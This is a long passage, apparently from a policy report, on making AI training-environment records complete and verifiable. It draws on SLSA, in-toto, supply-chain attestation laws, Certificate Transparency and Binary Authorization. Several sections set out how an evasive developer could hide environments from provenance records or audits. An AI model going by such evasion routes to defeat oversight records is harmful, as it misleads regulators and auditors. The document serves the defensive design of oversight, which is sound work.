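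There was also little practical experience to draw on at the time. CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto Joint Security Assessment* (completed May 2019) listed one public company case study, Datadog's. Speed did not appear to be an obstacle, since checking the in-toto records added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation in tests on a laptop.

### The statement format

in-toto's maintainers wrote on the SLSA blog in 2023 that some people who knew in-toto through SLSA were surprised to learn that it was more than a file format. SLSA recommends in-toto's newer format for attestations, which separates what a statement is about from what it contains. A review of the calendar task might look like this:

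| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Identifies one or more artifacts by digest | The calendar task archive and its SHA-256 digest |
| Predicate type | Identifies the kind of statement, so that software knows how to read the rest | "Reward-hacking review, version 1" |
| Predicate | Contains the statement itself | Passed on 12 May; names of the reviewers and the checks they ran |

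A signed envelope around the statement shows who made it. The same archive can be the subject of many statements, such as the vendor's provenance, an SBOM and the AI company's review. Each has its own type, so a program can distinguish a review from an SBOM.

SLSA recommends creating a new predicate type if no existing one fits. To record its training environments, an AI company could define an "environment inventory" predicate, with a checkpoint as its subject, without waiting for a change to in-toto. Other companies' software could verify the signature immediately but would need the predicate's definition to interpret the contents.

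SLSA also recommends attaching attestations to individual artifacts rather than to releases, because one release can include several artifacts built on different days. For a model whose environments changed partway through training, as Mythos Preview's did, this would mean attaching the record to a checkpoint rather than to the model's name.

### Build levels 0 to 3

in-toto lets each project choose its own steps and records. SLSA sets common requirements, arranged in levels, for what a record must contain and how hard it must be to forge. The first preview appeared in June 2021 and version 1.0 in April 2023. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 in November 2025.

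The version 1.2 specification has two tracks. The Build Track covers the making of a software package from its source code:

| Level | Main requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | None | None |
| Build 1 | The build platform automatically writes provenance, which may be incomplete and unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong version; anyone can easily forge the record |
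| Build 2 | A hosted platform, not someone's own workstation, writes and signs the provenance | Reveals changes made to the package or its provenance after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Prevents most tampering during the build, including by project members and people with stolen credentials |

At level 2, forging provenance takes a deliberate attack, although the attack may be easy. SLSA expects this to deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. The same reasoning might apply to a company. If its employees had to defeat a security control to leave 50 environments out of a record, the company would find it difficult to call the omission merely an embarrassing mistake.

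Level 3 deals with more determined attackers. In one of SLSA's examples, a platform runs all of a project's builds on the same machine. An attacker starts a malicious build, which waits for a legitimate one to begin and then swaps that build's source files. The legitimate build's provenance still lists the original files. At level 3, the platform must run each build on a fresh, isolated machine or something similar, and must stop builds from planting false files in storage that later builds reuse.

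These protections assume that the platform is trustworthy. SLSA calls the person or organisation that requests a build the "tenant" and treats the tenant as untrusted. The "control plane", the part of the platform that starts builds and signs the provenance, has to be outside the tenant's control. An open-source programmer who uses GitHub's build service is a tenant, and GitHub runs the control plane. Level 3 makes it very hard for the programmer to forge a record, but SLSA does not cover compromise of the platform itself, for example by a malicious insider.

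SLSA therefore says only that higher build levels would have made it harder for the SolarWinds attackers to forge provenance and remain on the build platform, not that they would have stopped the attack. Attackers with full control of the platform could have had it sign provenance that listed the correct source code for a malicious update. In 2026, malicious packages from the JavaScript project TanStack did carry valid attestations.

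An AI company that trains models on its own machines with its own software is both the tenant and the operator of the control plane. Level 3 could still protect the company from a researcher who tried to slip an unapproved environment into a run, but outsiders would have to trust the company's own account.

SLSA offers a partial remedy: assessing the platform. The operator can publish its own answers to a set of security questions or have an outside auditor certify the platform, in which case the evidence can stay private. One of the questions is whether the control plane ever completes a build without generating provenance. An auditor of a training platform would need to ask the same question, because a complete record of one run doesn't help find others that were never recorded.

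### What provenance contains

The table shows SLSA's main provenance fields for a release of the calendar library and for the invented run with 900 environments. SLSA does not define a build type for training, so the last column shows only one way to fill in the fields.

| Field | Calendar library | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Finished package | Final checkpoint, C2 |
| `builder.id` | The hosted build service | The training platform |
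| `buildType` | "Run the build file in a repository" | "Reinforcement-learning run, version 1" |
| `externalParameters` | Repository and branch | Location of the run's configuration file |
| `internalParameters` (optional) | Settings chosen by the build service | Settings chosen by the platform's operator |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Exact source version, compiler, other libraries | Exact configuration file, starting checkpoint C1, environments E1 to E900 |
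| `byproducts` (optional) | Build log | Training log |

External parameters are the tenant's instructions to the platform. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so a verifier has to compare them with expected values. In one of SLSA's examples, an attacker uses the right source code and build service but sets a compiler option that adds malicious behaviour. The verifier should reject the package because that option is not among the expected values.

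Resolved dependencies are the files the build fetched. If the external parameter is "the main branch of this repository", the matching dependency is the exact version the platform found there. For a training run, the external parameter might be "the latest version of the coding tasks", and the dependencies would be the tasks the platform loaded, identified by their digests.

At level 3, SLSA requires the platform to list every external parameter, but completeness of the dependency list is "best effort" at every level. At level 2, the tenant may write the dependency list itself. If a build script downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive, SLSA recommends listing both downloads but does not require it at any level.

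For training environments, this is the most important weakness in the format. An evasive developer could submit a configuration file listing 850 environments and include code that downloads another 50 after the run starts. The provenance could omit those 50 and still meet level 3. Moving the list of environments into the external parameters would not solve the problem, because the platform would then record only the 850 the developer listed.

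Listing the environments in a configuration file would still be worthwhile. SLSA recommends keeping settings in versioned files, because records are hard to verify when they contain long lists of parameters that change with every build. If the file contains the digest of each environment and the provenance contains the digest of the file, the developer cannot later substitute a different version of any of the 850 environments. However, the digests would not show that the file lists every environment used in training.

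The `subject` field is also weak because SLSA allows the tenant's own build steps to report the output's digest without the platform checking that the build produced that output. Under SLSA's reasoning, this is harmless in ordinary software. A malicious build can report the digest of a genuine package, but the provenance will still show the wrong source repository, so the verifier will reject it. Even if the platform did check, a build could produce the same file by copying it.

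An evasive developer also controls the source repository, so this reasoning gives much less reassurance. The developer could train C2 on all 900 environments using unrecorded machines. It could then start a recorded run that loads 850 environments, downloads the finished C2 and reports it as the result. The platform's signature would be genuine, so a verifier would have to find the download in the training code or repeat some of the training to discover the trick.

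### Checking provenance against expectations

SLSA points out that provenance does nothing unless somebody inspects it. "SLSA Is No Free Lunch," a 2022 post by Mike Lieberman on the SLSA blog, likewise says that generating an attestation does not "magically" protect anyone. A verifier first checks the signature, the artifact's digest and the identity of the build platform, then compares the source repository, build type and external parameters with expected values.

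The verifier can get those expectations in several ways. It may accept the first release it sees and check later ones for changes, or the producer may tell it what to expect. In some package collections, a package's name is also the address of its source code. Thousands of programmers may know the calendar library's official repository, so an attacker who builds from a copy of it will probably fail.

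Nobody outside an AI company has comparable knowledge of which environments a model should have been trained on. If the company supplies the list of expected environments, checking the provenance against it shows only that the company's two accounts agree. A regulator could set its own expectations, such as "no tasks that combine a browser with a payment account", but would have to examine the environments' contents to apply them.

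Companies may object to showing those contents to outsiders. SLSA's format for this is the verification summary attestation, in which a verifier signs a statement that an artifact passed or failed a particular policy. The public can see the result without seeing the evidence. An auditor could inspect all the environments on the list, including the 80 that the developer in the earlier example considered trade secrets, and publish a summary for checkpoint C2. The public would have to trust the auditor, who would still need a way to find environments missing from the list.

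### The Source Track

Build provenance can show which source code went into a build but not whether anyone reviewed that code. The first version of SLSA had some requirements for managing source code, but version 1.0 covered only builds. As SLSA (2025) explained during the review of version 1.2, the new Source Track brings those requirements back in a more thorough form.

At Source level 1, the organisation keeps its code in a version control system, which stores each version separately. Level 2 adds a permanent history and signed records of who changed what, and when. At level 3, the system also enforces rules the organisation has chosen, such as requiring every change to pass automated tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to review each change to a protected branch.

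This track would be useful for the environments themselves, since the files of a Harbor task fit easily into a version control system. At level 2, the label for a released version has to stay fixed, so nobody could move the label "calendar-bug-v3" to a version with a different test script. A level 3 system could enforce and record a rule such as the recertification Anthropic required after its April freeze. At level 4, no single employee could change the script.

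The track also has gaps. A level applies only from the version at which the organisation adopted it, not to earlier work. Organisations may also erase content from the history to meet legal or privacy requirements, and may keep the log of those removals private. That exception is reasonable for personal data, but it could make it harder to establish later what an environment had contained.

SLSA also lists ways to defeat code review that it does not currently address. Two reviewers may collude, a reviewer may approve a change without reading it, or the author may disguise malicious code so that an honest reviewer misses it. The organisation alone also decides what its software is for and what process it expects. If an AI company wants a task that rewards breaking into servers, two employees can review and approve it and fully comply with level 4.

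### Dependencies and a possible level 4

A SLSA level applies to one artifact and not to its dependencies, so a level 3 package may include a library with no provenance. SLSA gives the practical reason that if every dependency had to meet the same level, a project could not reach level 3 until its libraries, and the libraries and tools behind them, had reached it. The work would then begin with the least risky components.

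In training, the starting checkpoint is a dependency, and it may matter more than any other. Suppose a developer trains checkpoint C1 on 50 undisclosed environments, then uses C1 to start a fully recorded run on the other 850. The final checkpoint could have level 3 provenance even if C1 had none. A verifier who followed the chain backwards would notice the missing record. SLSA permits this recursive check but does not require it, so a rule for AI training would have to require provenance for every earlier checkpoint back to the start of training.

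The first draft of SLSA had a stricter fourth level. Version 1.2 describes four of its requirements as possible features of a future Build level 4:

- pinned dependencies, so that each build uses exactly the same inputs;
- hermetic builds, which use no inputs beyond the expected ones and, roughly speaking, run without network access;
- provenance that lists every dependency;
- reproducible builds, in which the same inputs always produce an identical output, bit for bit.

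A hermetic training run would stop the developer's code from downloading another 50 environments after the run starts. It would also change training considerably, because the 120 environments a vendor hosts on its own servers would have to move inside the sealed system, as would any language model used for grading. Level 3 requires nothing like this, and even allows a build to send work to an outside service that the platform does not control.

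Reproducible builds would let a second party repeat the build and compare the results, as in the in-toto deployments that used thresholds. SLSA does not currently require this, partly because some builds are hard to reproduce and partly because producers of closed-source software would have to share their code with rebuilders. SLSA also warns that a single attack could compromise all rebuilders running the same flawed software. Repeating a large model's whole training run would cost about as much as the original and might not produce identical weights.

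SLSA 1.2 appears to be the latest release as of October 2026. SLSA's working draft of the next version lists two more tracks. The Dependency Track could add requirements for the inputs that current levels leave to best effort. The Build Environment Track, which SLSA says covers "attested build environments", deals with the machines that run builds. In AI training, that means the training host, not the tasks and scoring programs. Evidence about the host could still help, because a verifier would have more reason to believe a record if it knew which software had written it.

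### Malicious producers

Neither a Dependency Track nor a fourth build level would by itself extend SLSA to dishonest producers. The specification states that "SLSA does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software", although SLSA can reduce insider risk in organisations the customer already trusts. For open-source software, provenance may make malicious behaviour easier to discover because it can lead readers to the public code. The specification states that SLSA has no solution for closed-source software from a malicious producer.

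SLSA advises customers to find some other basis for trust, either an open repository with enough active users that somebody is likely to notice bad code, or a producer with strong legal or reputational reasons to behave well. AI companies rarely publish the full set of environments behind their leading models, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the company's reputation and any penalties it would face for filing a false record.

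## Legal duties to list components and sign statements

A developer faces a penalty for a false record only if a law or contract imposes one. From 2022 until January 2026, the US government required its software suppliers to sign statements about how they made their software. The European Union has passed a law that will require manufacturers to keep SBOMs, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. None of these measures requires a record of training environments, although some could accommodate one.

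### Executive Order 14028 and the supplier's statement

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after FireEye detected the SolarWinds attack. The order (Federal Register, 2021) required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on secure software development. The practices it named included giving purchasers an SBOM for each product, keeping accurate data on the origin of code, and attesting to secure development. It also set out a plan to require the attestation in government contracts and then remove noncompliant products.

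The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made the attestation mandatory on 14 September 2022. Its memo *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), known as M-22-18, required agencies to obtain one from the producer before using software the memo covered. Agencies could also demand an SBOM if they considered the software important enough, but they did not have to, so federal suppliers had no general duty to provide SBOMs under the memo.

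A producer that could not attest to a practice could still sell its software, but it had to name the practice, describe what it did to reduce the risk, and submit a plan for fixing the gap. The agency could then accept the plan. A producer could also submit an assessment by an approved outside firm instead of its own statement.

OMB gave agencies 270 days to collect statements for critical software and a year for the rest. But the common form, CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), gives its release date as 11 March 2024, almost 18 months after the memo.

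### What the signature covered

The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the signer attested "to the best of my knowledge" that the company consistently followed four groups of practices:

- securing the "environments" in which it developed and built software, meaning machines and systems that correspond to the training host;
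- making a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy;
- maintaining provenance for its own code and for third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible";
- checking for security flaws and dealing with those it found.

These are promises about a company's practices. The form identified products by name, version and release date, and included no digests. A statement remained binding for future versions until the company notified the agencies that its practices had changed. The form could not have shown which source code went into a particular release.

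The wording would also be a poor model for training environments. Suppose the developer that trained on 900 environments and listed 850 had signed a statement that it "maintains provenance for training environments to the greatest extent feasible". To prove the statement false, a prosecutor would have to show that recording the other 50 was feasible and that the signer knew about them. A narrower statement would be easier to disprove: "The training runs behind checkpoint C2 used no environments other than the 850 listed here." One unlisted environment would make that false, although the prosecutor would still have to show what the signer knew.

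CISA warned that willfully giving false or misleading information on the form could violate 18 U.S.C. § 1001, a criminal statute. However, a company that submitted an outside assessment did not have to sign the form.

### The withdrawal in January 2026

OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 with *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05), which rescinded M-22-18 and the 2023 memo that had updated it. M-26-05 described the old policy as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also said the policy had diverted agencies from working out their own requirements and had neglected the threat from insecure hardware.

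OMB published no measurements with these criticisms. "Unproven" is fair for SBOMs, but "burdensome" is harder to judge because CISA's earlier estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes per response covers only the paperwork, not the cost of adopting the practices.

Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and each now sets its own security policies according to its risks. They may keep using CISA's form, and they may write contracts that require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request. For a cloud service, that SBOM should describe the system actually running. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from a single government-wide approach. A supplier with several federal customers could therefore face several sets of requirements, or none.

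The duty was easy to withdraw because it rested on memos. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already retracted a Biden directive to add a requirement to collect these forms to federal purchasing rules. The common form was compulsory for less than two years, so anyone designing an environment record meant to last for decades would want a statute or treaty to require it.

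### Two settlements over false cybersecurity claims

Although the form was withdrawn, companies can still be liable under the much older False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits false or misleading claims for payment to the US government. A cybersecurity statement can fall under the Act when a contract requires certain protections and the company sends invoices knowing it lacks them. In October 2021 the Justice Department began its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to pursue such cases.

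LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, had two US Navy contracts that required it to protect sensitive defence information and report a score for its own security. In October 2021 it gave itself 110, the highest possible score. Government assessors completed their own assessment in February 2024 and scored it −170, on a scale that goes down to −203. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* announced the settlement in June 2026. The case did not involve a whistleblower. The settlement was about three-quarters of what the company had received under the contracts, which Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) puts at about $682,000.

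In the other case, Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to resolve government allegations that from 2016 to 2023 it sold agencies machines with vulnerable software and falsely represented that the software met recognized security standards. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, had sued under a provision that lets private individuals bring a case on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Her share was $1.9 million, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

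Both companies settled without a finding of liability, and neither case concerned CISA's form. The cases show that a false statement about security can be expensive if someone discovers it, but not how many companies made false statements without being caught. The threat of liability did not prevent the alleged conduct, which lasted nearly four years at LOGZONE and more than seven at Illumina.

Such cases are a small part of the Justice Department's work. Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026) counts nine cyber settlements worth $52 million in the 2025 fiscal year, less than 1% of the $6.8 billion recovered under the Act. Settlements have continued since then. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* reports that Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2 million in September 2026.

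The False Claims Act could also apply to an environment record if a government agency bought access to a model and made a complete environment inventory a condition of the contract. A developer that invoiced the agency while knowing that its inventory omitted 50 environments would then be in much the same position as LOGZONE. Without such a contract, the Act would not help a regulator or the public.

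### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially on the EU market ("products with digital elements"), whoever the customer is. Manufacturers must identify the components in their products and draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The annex reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, requires the SBOM to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". A compliant SBOM could therefore leave out Log4j when it is an indirect dependency, as under the American minimum of 2021.

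The manufacturer decides whether to share the document with users and, if it does, must tell them where to find it, according to Springlex's copy of the law (2024). Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, can obtain it with a reasoned request, according to the reference page *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*. A similar arrangement might suit AI companies that regard their environments as trade secrets.

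As adopted in 2024, the Act applies in stages. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, but the SBOM duty and most others begin on 11 December 2027. A company that breaches the essential requirements, which include the SBOM, can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is €5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. A manufacturer that knowingly gave authorities a false SBOM in reply to a request might well have broken both rules.

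The Act covers some AI systems. If a phone app cannot work without its maker's model running on remote servers, the model can count as part of the product. If a high-risk AI system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements and its EU declaration of conformity shows this, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act.

Even so, the SBOM duty does not cover training environments, because it applies to the components a product contains, and the calendar-bug task is not a component of the finished model. The Act would usually not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, since the company never places it on the market.

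### Audits in Illinois and a register in California

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, a law for developers of the most powerful AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following earlier laws in California and New York. The law's main addition is a mandatory independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Reinforcement learning counts towards that total, so a developer near the threshold has to know how much computing power it used on its environments, but it does not have to name them. The audit duty applies to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

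These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and from 2028 they must hire an auditor each year to check whether they have complied with that part of the law. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report.

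The rules on frameworks, public reports and audits do not require a list of training environments. The report that accompanies a new model must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers also include machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments.

A developer could still bring an environment record under this law by promising in its framework to keep a signed inventory for every training run. It would then have a legal duty to comply with the framework, the auditor would have grounds to ask for the inventories, and a materially false statement about them would be illegal unless the developer had made it reasonably and in good faith. But the developer writes the framework, so an evasive one would leave out the promise or define "training run" so narrowly that the 50 environments fell outside it.

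Fines are also low for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can pursue them.

California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. A register could help developers or regulators find a suitable auditor for environment records and identify auditors with a poor history. It would not require developers to create those records.

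### Who would discover the missing environments?

Liability gives a company a reason to list all 900 environments, but the strength of that reason depends on both the size of the penalty for leaving some out and the chance of being caught. If a future law applied the EU's maximum fine of 2.5% of turnover to false environment records, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €500 million. If the developer put its chance of discovery at one in a hundred, the expected fine for lying would be at most €5 million. With a $1 million fine and the same odds, it would be $10,000.

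This calculation leaves out prison, lost contracts and damage to the company's reputation, any of which might frighten executives more than a fine. They too depend on somebody finding out. The ways in which people discover false statements about ordinary software work unevenly for training environments:

| Who might find out | With ordinary software | With 50 unlisted environments |
|---|---|---|
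| Customer | Scans the program and finds an unlisted library | Has only the model, which contains no environment files |
| Government assessor or auditor | Inspects the company's systems, as happened at LOGZONE | Can inspect machines and surviving logs, but the training may have finished long before |
| Supplier | May recognize its own component in the product | Knows what it sold, but perhaps not whether the buyer trained on it |
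| Employee | Reports what the company did, as happened at Illumina | May have built the environments, bought them or run the training |

LOGZONE was supposed to have its security controls in place continuously, so assessors could look for them on the day they arrived. An auditor of past training would lack that advantage, because once a training run ends, the developer can delete the environments and reuse the machines. The Illinois audit rules require a company to keep the auditor's report and any information it redacts from published documents, but they don't require it to keep training logs.

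Employees are probably the best hope of exposing an omission. Preparing, buying and running 50 environments would usually involve several people, and any one of them could contradict the signed inventory. Digests would help enforce the law here, because the company could not later claim that its list had included the missing tasks under another name. Illumina's case also shows that a whistleblower can receive a substantial reward when the government has paid because of a false claim.

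A company can limit the risk by telling few people. One engineer might see only a batch of tasks and another only a finished checkpoint, so neither knows the inventory is incomplete. Illinois has rules on internal reports by "covered employees", whom it defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who loads coding tasks into a training run may not fit that definition, and an outside vendor's staff almost certainly would not.

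## Certificate Transparency and Binary Authorization: refusing what is not on record

Fines and whistleblowers matter only after a company has left something off a record. Certificate Transparency and Binary Authorization deal with omissions earlier. Under Certificate Transparency, a web browser can reject a website's certificate if there is no evidence that it was published in a public log. Under Binary Authorization, Google's cluster manager can refuse to start a program that it cannot trace to reviewed source code. People can still create unrecorded certificates and programs, but using them is much harder.

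### DigiNotar's missing records

When a browser opens a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to the site's domain name. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and browsers come with a list of authorities to trust. In 2011, any authority on the list could sign a certificate for any domain, and the domain's owner had no reliable way to find out.

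DigiNotar, a Dutch company, was one of those authorities. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, traced a break-in at the company to 17 June 2011. The intruder issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for Google's domains, which attackers used for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, before the certificate's contents appeared publicly on 28 August.

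The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not say whether there were more. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on those servers, and the investigators found signs of tampering. Some servers also held serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore warned that the absence of suspicious log entries did not rule out unauthorized activity.

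Outside audits had not prevented this. An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard for certificate authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* recounts that the company was declared bankrupt on 20 September 2011.

An auditor faces much the same problem, even without an intruder, when an AI developer keeps the only log of its training runs. If the developer can edit that log, the auditor learns very little from finding no trace of the 50 unlisted environments in it.

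### Publishing certificates before browsers accept them

Laurie and Langley (2011), in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, proposed a remedy that November. They wanted to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. Their proposal became Certificate Transparency, which usually works like this:

1. The authority sends the contents of a new certificate to one or more public logs.
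2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed period.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the timestamps and refuses a certificate that lacks them.
5. Domain owners, or services working for them, read the new log entries and look for certificates that they did not request.

According to Langley's blog, ImperialViolet (2012), the log's operator promises at step 2 to publish the entry because waiting for publication would delay every new certificate. A dishonest operator might never publish it. Browsers can guard against this by requiring timestamps from several independent logs, and anyone holding a timestamp can later demand proof that the log contains the entry.

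The authority has a strong reason to carry out step 1 because of what happens at step 4. APNIC's *Certificate Transparency to the rescue* (2017) says that certificates that are not in the logs should not exist, and that browsers should not trust any that do. An authority can still sign a certificate in secret, but a browser that enforces this rule will reject it. This avoids the hardest part of proving completeness, which is showing that the log contains every certificate in the world. It is enough to show that browsers will reject any certificate without evidence of logging.

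The logs do not check whether the domain owner asked for a certificate. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* leaves that check to the people reading the logs. A rogue certificate with valid timestamps will work until someone notices it and gets it revoked. Even if the log operates correctly, the certificate can be in use for up to twice the publication deadline before anyone can find it there.

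### How a Merkle tree works

Readers could check a log by downloading all of it, but that would be slow for a browser. Certificate Transparency arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row combines the two hashes below it. A log with eight entries looks like this:

```
                    root
                /          \
          H(1-4)            H(5-8)
          /    \            /    \
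     H(1-2)  H(3-4)    H(5-6)  H(7-8)
      /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
     1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

The numbers in the bottom row stand for the hashes of the individual entries. With ‖ meaning "followed by", Laurie and colleagues define the two kinds of hash as follows:

- hash of an entry = HASH(0x00 ‖ entry)
- hash of a pair = HASH(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The different first bytes prevent someone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Changing one letter in any entry changes the root. The log signs the root and the current number of entries, and publishes a new signed root as it grows.

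An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose entry 3 is the signed inventory for a training run. The log gives the verifier H(1-2), H(5-8) and the hash of entry 4. The verifier hashes the inventory and combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get H(3-4). Combining that with H(1-2) gives H(1-4), and combining H(1-4) with H(5-8) gives a root. If it matches the log's signed root, the inventory is in the log. A forger would have to find different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

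The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and the number of levels increases slowly as the log grows. A log of 16,384 (2<sup>14</sup>) entries has 14 levels. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 448 bytes, while the hashes of all the entries would take 524,288 bytes. Even if a developer logged five million tasks separately, the proof for each would need at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

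A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor saved the root, H(1-4), when the log had four entries. The log now has eight, so it sends the auditor H(5-8). The auditor combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new root. If the log had altered, removed or reordered any of the first four entries, the result would not match. For other sizes the proof may need more hashes, up to 15 (480 bytes) in a log that has grown to 16,384 entries.

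With these proofs, a developer that logged its inventory of 850 environments when training ended could not quietly substitute a different one after an incident. To protect trade secrets, it could log only the inventory's digest and show the inventory itself to an auditor, who would hash it and check the inclusion proof.

However, an inventory can be false even if its proof is valid, and no equally short proof can show that something is missing from the log. Laurie and colleagues require a monitor to inspect every new entry in each log it watches.

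A dishonest log can also keep two trees and show each to a different reader. Both trees would pass their consistency checks, so readers would have to compare roots with each other to detect this. Laurie and colleagues call ways of making this comparison an active research area and say that each log has to be treated as a trusted third party in the meantime. An AI developer should therefore not run the only log of its own training.

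### Symantec and the 23 certificates

On 1 January 2015, Chrome began requiring Extended Validation certificates to be logged. For these certificates, the authority makes additional checks on the organisation behind the website. On 14 September that year, Symantec's Thawte brand submitted one to the logs for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found it through the logs. Symantec had created it during internal testing, and it was valid for only one day. Google had no reason to think that anyone had used it against users.

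When Google asked Symantec how many others there were, Symantec admitted to 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, writes that Google found several more using the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec then carried out another audit and reported 2,622 more certificates, 164 for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

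Most of these certificates were not in the logs, because Chrome did not yet require logging for ordinary ones. But an outsider found enough evidence in the logs to show that Symantec's first answer was wrong, and Symantec found the rest when it had to look again. An AI developer's first answer could be just as incomplete, as Anthropic's first search of its evaluation transcripts was.

The 2,458 certificates for unregistered domains also show where monitoring is weak. Google has the most reason to object to an unauthorised certificate for google.com, but a domain without an owner may have nobody looking out for it. Most training environments would be in the same position as the unowned domain. The vendor of the calendar-bug task could search a log for its own product, but nobody outside the developer would have a similar reason to examine a task the developer built itself, so a regulator would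 have to pay someone to read the entries.

Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from 1 June 2016, and said that Chrome might show a warning page for those that did not comply. In January 2017, a post to a public Mozilla newsgroup drew attention to other questionable certificates. Google does not attribute that discovery to the logs. The investigation found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security deficiencies at those organisations.

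Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced that Chrome would stop accepting certificates from Symantec's old systems. Symantec chose to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another certificate authority. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 rejected certificates that the old systems had issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, scheduled for April 2018, rejected those issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70, scheduled for that October, was to reject nearly all the rest. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned website operators that their sites would break in major browsers if they did not replace the affected certificates.

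Google was in an unusually strong position because it owned the domain in the first certificate, operated some of the logs and made a browser that Symantec's customers could not ignore. Symantec could still sign any certificate, but websites would not pay for ones that Chrome rejected. Even so, more than a year passed between the announcement in September 2017 and the planned release of Chrome 70, because so many sites depended on Symantec. A business that built its products around one AI model might find it similarly hard to drop the model as soon as a record turned out to be false.

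### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google applies a comparable rule to its own employees. Its cluster manager, Borg, assigns programs to machines in clusters of up to tens of thousands. Binary Authorization for Borg checks a program's provenance before Borg starts it. Google (2019) explains how this reduces insider risk, which for Google includes attackers using an employee's stolen credentials. Google later put the system's main ideas into SLSA, and Lees and Chuvakin (2025) describe the company as still using the system.

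Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the process in detail. At least one engineer other than the author reviews most code changes. An isolated build system then compiles the code and signs its provenance. When an employee asks Borg to run the program, Borg checks the provenance and the job's configuration against the service's policy. If both comply, Borg starts the job and gives it the cryptographic identity it needs to reach other services and their data. Otherwise, Borg rejects the job, even if the employee normally has permission to run jobs for that service.

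By default, the policy requires that Google be able to trace the program to readable source code, that the code be in the specified part of the company's repository, and that the configuration have gone through the same process as the code. The last requirement prevents an employee from starting an approved program with a setting that sends user data elsewhere.

In AI training, a scheduler with a similar check could refuse to start a run if a rogue researcher had swapped the calendar task's test script after review. The run's configuration would have to list exact digests, because requesting the "latest" version could let the altered task through.

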